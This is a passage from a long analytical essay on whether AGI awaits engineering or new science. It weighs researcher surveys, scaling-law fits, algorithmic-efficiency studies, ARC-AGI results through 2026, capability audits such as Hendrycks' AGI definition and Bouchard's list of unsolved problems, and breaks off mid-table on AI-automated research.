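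Past surveys give only limited reassurance about researchers' judgement. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer than 50. On most definitions of AGI, the majority who expected it within 50 years were wrong. If Agüera y Arcas is right that AGI came with the first language models, the group that said 20 to 50 years was right.

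Experts have also been too pessimistic. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the typical estimate was that AI would write high-school essays in 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. The questions sound almost the same, but the combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

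A more useful survey would separate the views that AAAI's question combined. Researchers could estimate the chance of AGI by 2036 twice, first assuming that developers used only published methods and spent as much as they liked on computing power, and then with new methods allowed. Those who named a missing idea could describe an experiment that would show it wasn't missing. If their descriptions agreed, that would be some evidence that researchers knew what they were looking for. McCarthy, who thought in 1972 that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems, would probably have expected disagreement. In 2026 Millière told Scienceline that researchers still "fundamentally disagree" about what AI needs to match human intelligence.

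## Measurements of AI progress: does more of the same keep working?

Researchers who expect AGI to need only engineering get their best evidence from scaling laws. A scaling law predicts a model's loss before training, and anyone with enough computers can train the model and check the prediction.

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Researchers measure the quality of its predictions by its loss. They record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm and average the results, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add text, computation or parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more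 than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a set how much loss a limited model size adds, and how quickly this shrinks as N grows.
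- B and b do the same for a limited amount of text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. Their corrected fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds 0.0815 to the loss and its limited text adds 0.0752, for a total of 1.974. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text takes about 100 times the computation. Under the formula, its loss is 1.886, which removes 56% of the avoidable loss above E. The typical probability given to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no model could exceed 16.2%.

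A company can make this calculation before paying for the larger model, much as an engineer calculates the load on a bridge. Scaling laws therefore come close to meeting the definition of a governing principle, but only for loss.

### How exact the law is

Extrapolations from small models have sometimes misled developers. Under Kaplan's scaling law, a company with ten times more computation should make its model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann found that it should make both about 3.2 times larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

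The published constants in Hoffmann's formula were also not the best fit, because the software stopped too early. They implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, but Chinchilla used about 20, and the corrected fit agrees with Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required some 600,000 training runs. Even in the corrected fit, E has a standard error of 0.03, a third of the gain from the hundredfold increase in computation. For the largest training runs, the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

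Researchers were still arguing about the formula in 2026. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports almost the same constants from the same data, but more flexible statistical methods fit the data better. Fitting each model size separately gives values of b from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula uses only 0.37. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, its errors in predicting larger models were about a third as large as those of Hoffmann's formula, although the two formulas were almost equally accurate on the farthest extrapolations.

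*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's method remains popular. Researchers search for the five constants from 4,500 starting combinations and keep the best result, but the paper describes how different constants can fit the same data about equally well. So although the evidence that loss falls smoothly is strong, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, and that uncertainty grows the further a forecaster extrapolates.

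### Why loss falls at the rate it does

Nobody has an accepted theory from which these formulas follow. According to Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. They propose one for the case in which developers have plenty of computing power but limited text. It has four steps:

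1. Words have less to do with each other the further apart they are. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β.
2. A model that learns from P tokens can't tell a correlation weaker than about 1/√P from chance. It can therefore use earlier words only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. The next word is easier to predict with more of the preceding words. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum as n^−γ.
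4. Together, these imply that the avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

If β is 1 and γ is 0.3, a model trained on 100 times more text can use words ten times further back, which halves its avoidable loss. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple AI-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. They also measured β, and when they trained small models on the same texts, loss fell at close to the predicted rate.

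The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the words within its reach. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for networks with few layers, and they have tested the theory only on those two collections. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives falling loss from language statistics, starting from how often people use different words, but it doesn't predict the exact exponents.

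If a theory like this holds for the largest models, it could do for language models some of what Carnot's theory did for steam engines. Developers would know why loss falls as it does and where it should stop falling, but the theory would still predict only loss, not what a model can do.

### From loss to abilities

The link between loss and particular abilities is much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how models' task scores change as their loss falls. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Larger models do steadily better on some tasks, stop improving on others, and get worse on a few.

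Forecasters may be able to work around this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of many openly available models to predict how scores develop. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it worked for types of model that were not in its training data. This method relies on trial and measurement and doesn't require knowing why scores rise. But the network needs a model's earlier scores, so it is presumably of little use for tasks that every model so far has failed completely, which are the tasks where people most suspect that a principle is missing.

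### A few large ideas or many small ones

Developers also make progress by finding methods that need less computation for a given result. If these savings come from many small refinements, companies can expect them to continue fairly steadily. If most come from a few large ideas, progress depends more on when someone has the next one.

Progress in older kinds of software seems to have come mostly from small refinements. Katja Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI researchers, compared several fields in 2013, including chess programs and physics simulations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware did, mostly in small steps. She considered her estimates optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice problems where progress is fast.

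Language models look different. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues undid a small transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so the total saving over an LSTM, the kind of network the transformer replaced, was a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

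They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the refinements contributed little to the growth of this advantage.

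Extending the curves to a typical large budget of 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The switch to transformers accounts for 8.5, and the change from Kaplan's balance of model size and text to Hoffmann's accounts for another 1.9. Everything else they could count adds 1.4. They conclude that progress came in rare jumps separated by long periods of refinement.

This conclusion depends on extrapolating from the study's own models to ones that used tens of thousands of times more computation. If the gap between the two curves' slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total saving could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and less favourable assumptions widen the range further. The two large changes account for most of the saving in every version of the calculation. But the study stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on improvements in training data,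 which other researchers consider important.

The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with the training budget. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year with a larger budget. Its models will seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM of equal performance, even though the design hasn't changed and there is no gain over an ordinary transformer. Some of what forecasters have measured as a steady flow of better methods may therefore be the effect of one discovery, which increased as budgets grew.

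*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that better methods have mostly helped large models, but suggests this could be partly because researchers developed methods to suit the larger models companies were building. If budgets had stayed small, researchers might have looked for different improvements and found them. If so, the past decade is a poor guide to what researchers could discover without more computation.

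Researchers can also easily overlook a new method whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher could therefore test an important new method correctly on a small model and still discard it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of more computation from that of better methods in another way. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It estimates the effect of computation from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods, and attributes the rest of the progress to better methods. On this estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and slightly more than half of the yearly gain at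 the frontier would continue even if computing budgets stopped growing.

The margin of error runs from no saving in computation to a fiftyfold saving a year, because the three LLaMA families give very different results. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found this to be false for the largest improvement. The estimation method combines the effects of all ideas, so it can't distinguish one large advance, such as the transformer, from a hundred small refinements. The evidence suggests that the savings came mainly from a few large ideas, but most of it comes from one study with small models.

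### Reasoning models

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. To make such a model, developers start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers they can check. The model writes long attempts, and the developers use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The finished model writes at length before it answers, which makes each answer more expensive.

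People who see reasoning models as an engineering achievement can point out that every ingredient was already known. Turing suggested training machines with rewards and punishments in 1950, AlphaGo had learned partly by reinforcement, and Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their steps. Developers mainly had to wait for language models good enough to find some right answers to reward. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation. The computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so the improvement equaled roughly 20 months of that growth.

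The case for a new principle starts from the formula for loss, which has no term for how long a model reasons before answering. Extending the curves in 2022 therefore could not have shown how much this would matter. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the best language models went from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times more computation. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which may have raised its scores.

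On broader measures the jump is much smaller. Ho and colleagues call reasoning models a paradigm shift, but a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have been only slightly too low a year later. They found that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, but that was several months before o1. Their method also wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

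Reasoning models are probably best classed as a goal reached by trial and measurement. Developers knew roughly what to try, but they could not predict from theory whether it would work or how well. In that respect o1 resembles the F-1's injector, which engineers also made from familiar parts and could judge only by testing. Once o1 worked, other companies copied it within months, which would be surprising if it had required knowledge that only OpenAI had.

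### The ARC tests

Chollet began the ARC tests in 2019 to test for abilities he thought models would not gain just by getting larger. In the early versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a new rule, so the tests are hard to pass by remembering training data.

On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best language model scored 3.0% in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, ran a public competition that year that attracted 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24%. The competition's homepage described AGI as unsolved, with "New ideas still needed". By September 2026 the best score was 95.0%, by OpenAI's own figure. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main development of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system writes a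 possible solution to a puzzle, gets feedback on how well it works, revises it and repeats. This may have been one of the new ideas ARC Prize was hoping for, though programmers already work in much the same way.

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third version in March 2026. It consists of simple video games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the number of moves a good human beginner needs divided by the number the system needs, with the result squared and capped at 100%. A system that completes a level in ten times as many moves as the human therefore gets 1%. Scores were near zero in the spring, partly because of this penalty and partly because the models failed to finish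 most of the games.

| System | Official setup | Keeping its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.37% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

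When GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put scores near the test's ceiling by the end of the year. He was half joking, but Astra came close within a few months.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how models failed in the spring. In one game, the player has to pour paint from a bucket to copy a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 soon identified the controls for turning the bucket and pouring the paint, but never worked out that it had to line the bucket up before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about matching keys for the arcade game Breakout. An observer could reasonably have concluded that language models lacked some principle for learning how an unfamiliar world works.

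Part of the problem was simply that the official test setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the same model with settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older material when it grew too long. The model then finished all six levels of the paint game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, compared with 7.8% officially. That is nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI claims only a threefold one, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. OpenAI used existing settings and did not retrain the model.

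Chollet considers settings of this kind fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. He rightly rejects software that contains knowledge of the games. With a program people had written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The models themselves also improved, since scores under the official setup rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about five months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned each game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. Models had seemed to lack this ability in the spring.

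It is harder to say how the companies achieved it. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained the model on similar puzzles, because the format was public by then. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on that type of game, though they can't show what data Anthropic used. Companies keep most of their methods secret, so outsiders also can't rule out that a company has found an important new idea.

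The people behind the test had said in advance that a high score would not amount to AGI. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired to work on ARC-AGI-3, said people could be confident that AGI had not arrived while the test was unsolved, but solving it would not show that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and aims each test at whatever gap remains. Short games with simple rules cover only a small part of the skills humans can learn.

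This reply is logically sound, and Donkers gave it before Astra's result, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But it also limits what failing the next test would show. Models have now mastered three tests designed around their weaknesses, the latest within six months of its release. So a very low score on such a test is evidence of a gap, but only weak evidence that closing it needs a new principle.

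### What a smooth trend can hide

Someone who had measured the progress of language models up to 2016 could have extended the trend to 2023 and been roughly right without foreseeing the transformer. The forecast would have worked because researchers then invented the transformer. A trend that includes past discoveries can predict future progress only if discoveries of similar value keep coming, so a forecaster who extends it is assuming that researchers will keep finding new ideas.

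Gundlach and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a missing idea slows progress. Without the transformer, developers in 2023 would have needed about 352 times more computation for the same result. At the rate budgets were growing, they would have reached it about four years later. The true delay could be much shorter or longer, and LSTMs might have stopped improving before then. But this kind of missing idea slows progress without stopping it, and enough money can make up for its absence. If AGI requires only new ideas like this, it is closer to an engineering-limited goal than people who say it needs breakthroughs may realise.

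A smooth rise in average scores could easily hide the absence of a principle that no amount of computation can replace. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities and researchers have a test for each. As models grow, nine scores rise from 20% to 80%, while the tenth stays at zero because nobody knows the principle behind it. The average rises from 18% to 72%. If all ten scores had risen together, the average would have gone from 20% to 80%, and its curve would have looked almost the same. If nobody had thought of a test for the tenth ability, the average would cover only the other nine and rise from 20% to 80% even though the tenth was missing.

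Extending their trend, Ho and colleagues expect the best models of October 2028 to be ahead of GPT-5 by about three times as much as GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5. They admit the forecast's weakness, which is that it isn't clear which tasks such a model could do, and that their tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

Scores on a single ability are more useful. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that some ability needs an undiscovered principle. If it does, scores have a 10% chance of rising sharply within a year, because someone might discover the principle. If it doesn't, the chance is 60%. A sharp rise should lower the forecaster's probability that the principle was missing at the start to 14%, and a year without one should raise it to 69%. On these assumptions, the events of 2026 are good evidence that learning the rules of a short game did not need a new principle. They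 are much weaker evidence about abilities that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure, such as remembering months of work on the same project.

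## Audits of missing abilities: what would still have to be discovered?

An average score can rise while one ability stays at zero, so some researchers examine each ability separately. They define AGI as a list of abilities, score current systems on each one, and judge how large an advance would close each gap. AGI is close to being engineering-limited if ordinary work can close every gap, but if even one gap requires an unknown principle, AGI can't be built until someone discovers that principle.

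Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made a list of this kind in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose the abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many mental tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and drew their ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10% of a system's AGI score, and 100% counts as AGI.

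Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the last step in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article from the same month, October 2025. Adam Khoja had helped to write the definition. They sort advances in AI into three sizes:

- Business-as-usual research and engineering makes steady, incremental improvements.
- A standard breakthrough is about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024.
- A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as the transformer did.

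| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Advance still needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Already at human level |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Already at human level |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Already at human level |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Standard breakthrough |
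| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Business as usual |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

They think no gap needs a paradigm shift, and they expect only long-term memory storage, which they equate with continual learning, to need a breakthrough. If reasoning models came from trial and measurement, as their history suggests, then on this view nothing AGI needs is science-limited.

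### How they judged each gap

Some of the verdicts are based on trends. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a scene, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%.

Others rest on a diagnosis of why models fall short. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test, but the best ones gained 15 to 40 points and overtook most people when they received the same puzzles as text. They could evidently reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them. Khoja and Hiscott also point to Sesame AI, a start-up whose voice models sounded better than those of the largest companies. They infer that the large companies had the knowledge but gave audio low priority.

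They use a similar comparison for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them, while Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often. Methods that one company already uses can probably help another, but Claude had not quite reached the human level either.

The verdict on intuitive physics has the least support. IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, has models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance, so Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to extend, and they did not explain why models fail. They classed the gap as business as usual because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That may be true, but the same reasoning applies to any ability that models lack, including one that needs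 an undiscovered principle. LeCun, who thinks understanding the physical world will take a new kind of system, could accept all their figures and still reject this verdict.

### A forecast from the list

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Counting from October 2025, these forecasts imply that if no such model has been released yet, the chance of a release within a year is about 20% until the end of 2028 and about 37% after that. This chance rises over time, as the chance of finishing a bridge does while its builders work through a list of stages.

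In a later, undated note on the Khoja and Hiscott article, Khoja wrote that the newest models made him "more confident" in this forecast, but he did not change the numbers. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also reach 95% in autumn 2028, but extending that line assumes that long-term memory storage, which still scored zero, will soon start to catch up.

A system would need at least half the points for memory storage to score above 95%. But avoiding hallucinations is worth only 4%, so a system that constantly made things up could still score 96%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single total can mislead. They write that a system with 90% and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also accept that two people could give the same system different totals, because graders assign the points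 by hand.

The blog post *Continual Learning* mentions a proposal by another researcher, Fourati, to replace the plain average with generalised means, which penalise weak abilities more heavily. One of these takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 49%. Another, the geometric mean, takes the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which gives GPT-5 zero because it scored zero for memory storage. How close GPT-5 was to AGI therefore depends largely on how much a strong ability can make up for a missing one.

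### The verdicts a year later

The verdict on abstract reasoning has held up best. In October 2025 models were still below human level on the ARC puzzles, but within a year they had nearly mastered the second and third versions.

Vision has improved more slowly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released soon after the article, ranked first on a set of vision tests that includes navigation and intuitive physics, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. On some tests of text or vision, it beat models only weeks older by ten points or more. But in July 2026, Epoch AI's page on MindCube still put people at about 95% on part of the test and described the leading models as far lower. GPT-5's gain of 21 points over GPT-4o nevertheless suggests that developers were making progress.

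Physical understanding still looks weak on tests similar to IntPhys 2. *WorldBench* (2026) tested five models from 2025 or earlier on written questions about physical scenes. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 49.7% right, only slightly better than chance. A model with 32 billion parameters beat one with 72 billion from the same family, so size alone did not help much. In November 2026, *TriPhysBench* (2026) tested six newer models on problems that combine seeing, physical knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average score, 0.50 out of 1. It did 17 points better on questions that depended on knowledge than on those that depended on measurement, which fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that perception is often the real obstacle.

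These are different tests, so their scores can't show how much models have improved since IntPhys 2. The six models also did not include GPT-6 Astra. The scores do suggest that a year of business as usual has not solved the problem. The evidence on hallucinations still comes mostly from comparing GPT-5 with Claude, which shows that known methods can reduce hallucinations but not that they can bring them down to the human level.

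### Continual learning

Developers normally fix a model's parameters at the end of training, so using the model does not change them. To help it remember, they give it long documents to read or let it search a database of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strong ability is used to cover for a missing one. The researchers expect that giving the model long documents will fail for work that builds on days or weeks of experience, partly because the model has to process all the material again.

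A more direct solution would be to keep adjusting the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module that changes with experience while the rest of the model stays fixed. But a network trained on something new tends to get worse at what it learned before.

Remembering is also different from learning, as *Continual Learning* points out. If a company tells a new bookkeeper to use a different format for the balance sheet, an AI system with good notes could look up the same instruction and follow it. But after six months the bookkeeper has also become quicker at spotting suspicious invoices, though nobody has told her how. Notes alone may not give the system that kind of skill.

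Many of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are of the first kind, such as recalling a grocery list or the plot of a film from last weekend. A system with excellent notes might therefore earn most of the 10% for memory storage without learning anything in the second sense, and the audit would wrongly show that gap closing.

Khoja and Hiscott expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, because the large companies are now working hard on the problem and already have promising ideas. Dario Amodei, for example, has suggested updating a model's parameters while it reads. The companies' effort is a weak reason, since cancer also had plenty of attention after 1971. The promising ideas are a better reason, because researchers can build small systems that keep learning and measure how much those systems forget, so the problem looks like one they can work on by trial and measurement. Nobody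 knows yet whether methods that work in small systems will work in large ones.

*Continual Learning* draws the opposite conclusion from the same zero. It argues that forecasters can extend a curve in other areas but have none to extend here, so any confident date for AGI is an illusion. The table gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-4 had four zeros, and by 2025 three of them had risen to 7%, 4% and 6%. Two of those increases are weak evidence, because the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not take in images or sound, and developers already had methods for both. Reasoning is a better example, since it rose to 7% after a breakthrough that few people had dated in advance. A zero makes a forecast very uncertain, but it doesn't show that the ability is far away.

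GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests that the workarounds can go further than critics expected. But those games are short, while a job lasts for months. In February 2026, Amodei argued that models might not need continual learning, which suggests that Anthropic had not solved it by then.

### Bouchard's competing list

A month after Khoja and Hiscott's article, Yarrow Bouchard published *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, which treats all six of its problems as basic science:

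- Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks at several levels. To make a sandwich you have to get bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which means stepping over the cat.
- Continual learning is the one problem that both lists treat as needing more than ordinary work.
- Learning from video is difficult because a single pixel means almost nothing, whereas a word has a meaning that a model can build on.
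- Data efficiency is the ability to learn from few examples.
- Generalisation is the ability to deal with things unlike anything in the training data.
- Reliability matters because many jobs need a success rate far above 90%.

Bouchard complains that the ten-ability definition does not address objections about data efficiency, generalisation or learning from video. This is mostly fair, although some of these problems appear on the list, usually as small items with easy tests.

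| Bouchard's problem | Closest item in the definition | Weight | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Planning, with an example about scheduling a 14-day trip to three cities | 1% | 1% |
| Continual learning | Long-term memory storage | 10% | 0% |
| Learning from video | Answering questions about films and spotting impossible events | Part of 8% | Partial |
| Data efficiency and generalisation | Finding a rule from a few examples or from feedback | 5% | 2% |
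| Reliability | Avoiding hallucinations | 4% | 0% |

GPT-5 got full marks for planning, yet few people would trust it to organise a whole house move. Bouchard also questions whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. GPT-4 scored above 100 on an IQ test in 2023, and hardly anyone concluded that it was as intelligent as an average person. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by advising graders to rephrase questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals, and by not accepting a good score on one set of questions as proof of an ability.

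Today's models learn once from a fixed collection of data and then stop, so one reply to Bouchard is that most of the problems come down to continual learning. Bouchard answers that a system could keep learning and still learn very slowly. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of simulated play, over 2,500 times what a professional needs by Bouchard's generous estimate of human practice. Developers can speed up a simulated game, but they can't speed up a year in a hospital pharmacy.

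The answer is correct, and it shows that the two problems are separate. But the comparison with AlphaStar is not quite fair, because a person who takes up StarCraft already knows a lot about the world, while AlphaStar had learned only StarCraft. A better test is how fast a system picks up a new task after its general training. GPT-6 Astra did well by that standard on the short games of ARC-AGI-3. Language models' recent proofs in mathematics also count against Bouchard's 2025 claim that they had never produced a correct new idea in any field. So the claim that language models have made no progress on these problems is now hard to defend, even if much of the gap remains.

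Bouchard counts human-level data efficiency as part of what AGI means. Others reply that AI can do most work without learning as efficiently as people, since it is so much faster and cheaper, just as planes fly without flapping their wings. They may be right about jobs, but an AI that did most work this way still wouldn't be AGI by Bouchard's definition.

Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%, which is very confident given that Bouchard also says progress in basic science is hard to predict. If the six problems are independent and researchers have a 5% chance of solving each one in any year, the chance that they solve all six within seven years is just under 0.1%. With a 10% yearly chance for each, it is 2%. If a single idea would solve all six, even a 5% yearly chance of finding it gives 30%. Bouchard's estimate is therefore plausible only if the problems are both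 hard and largely unrelated, and nobody knows whether data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning are three problems or one.

### Abilities that nobody listed

An audit can find only the missing abilities that are on its list. For example, anyone listing the atomic bomb's unsolved problems in 1943 would have left out plutonium-240, because nobody had yet measured how often its atoms split on their own.

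The ten-ability list can miss abilities that nearly every healthy adult shares. Psychologists built the theory behind it by studying how people's test scores differ, and a shared ability would hardly affect those differences. Similarly, someone who studied how cars differ would list speed, comfort and fuel consumption, but might never mention wheels, since every car has them. The missing abilities might include learning a workplace's unwritten habits within a few weeks, or remembering what a long project is for. Machines could lack these abilities completely and still do well on all ten items.

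Comparing different people's lists helps a little. Demis Hassabis has named hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the things AI lacks, and these match two of Bouchard's six problems. All three lists include some form of lasting memory, which makes it the most credible candidate for a missing principle. But people who read the same papers and use the same models are likely to overlook the same things.

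A test of whole jobs doesn't depend on a list of abilities. The Center for AI Safety runs one called the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents paid freelance projects from 23 kinds of work. If a system scored 100% on the ten abilities and still failed many of these projects, either it would lack specialist know-how, which the definition deliberately leaves out, or the list would be missing an ability. Researchers would have to examine how the projects went wrong to find out which.

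## Observations of AI systems doing research: would automation shorten both kinds of wait?

AI systems already do a large part of the AI research at the companies that build them. This suggests that it may not matter much whether AGI is science-limited or engineering-limited, because AI agents can do the engineering quickly and can also look for any discovery that AGI needs.

Automation would probably shorten the wait for engineering goals. When people know which tasks remain, extra workers usually finish them sooner, although they can't speed up some steps, such as the weeks concrete takes to harden. Extra workers shorten the wait for a discovery only if they make more attempts that could succeed. If a thousand seismologists all study the same wrong signal, they won't find the right one any sooner than ten would.

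### If building becomes ten times faster

In the earlier two-step model, a discovery with a 1% chance in the first year is followed by five years of construction. If AI systems cut the construction to six months, the effect on the forecast would depend on how much they also sped up the search for the discovery.

| What AI systems speed up | Chance of success within 20 years | Even chance of success within |
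|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 104 years |
| Construction tenfold | 16% | 99.5 years |
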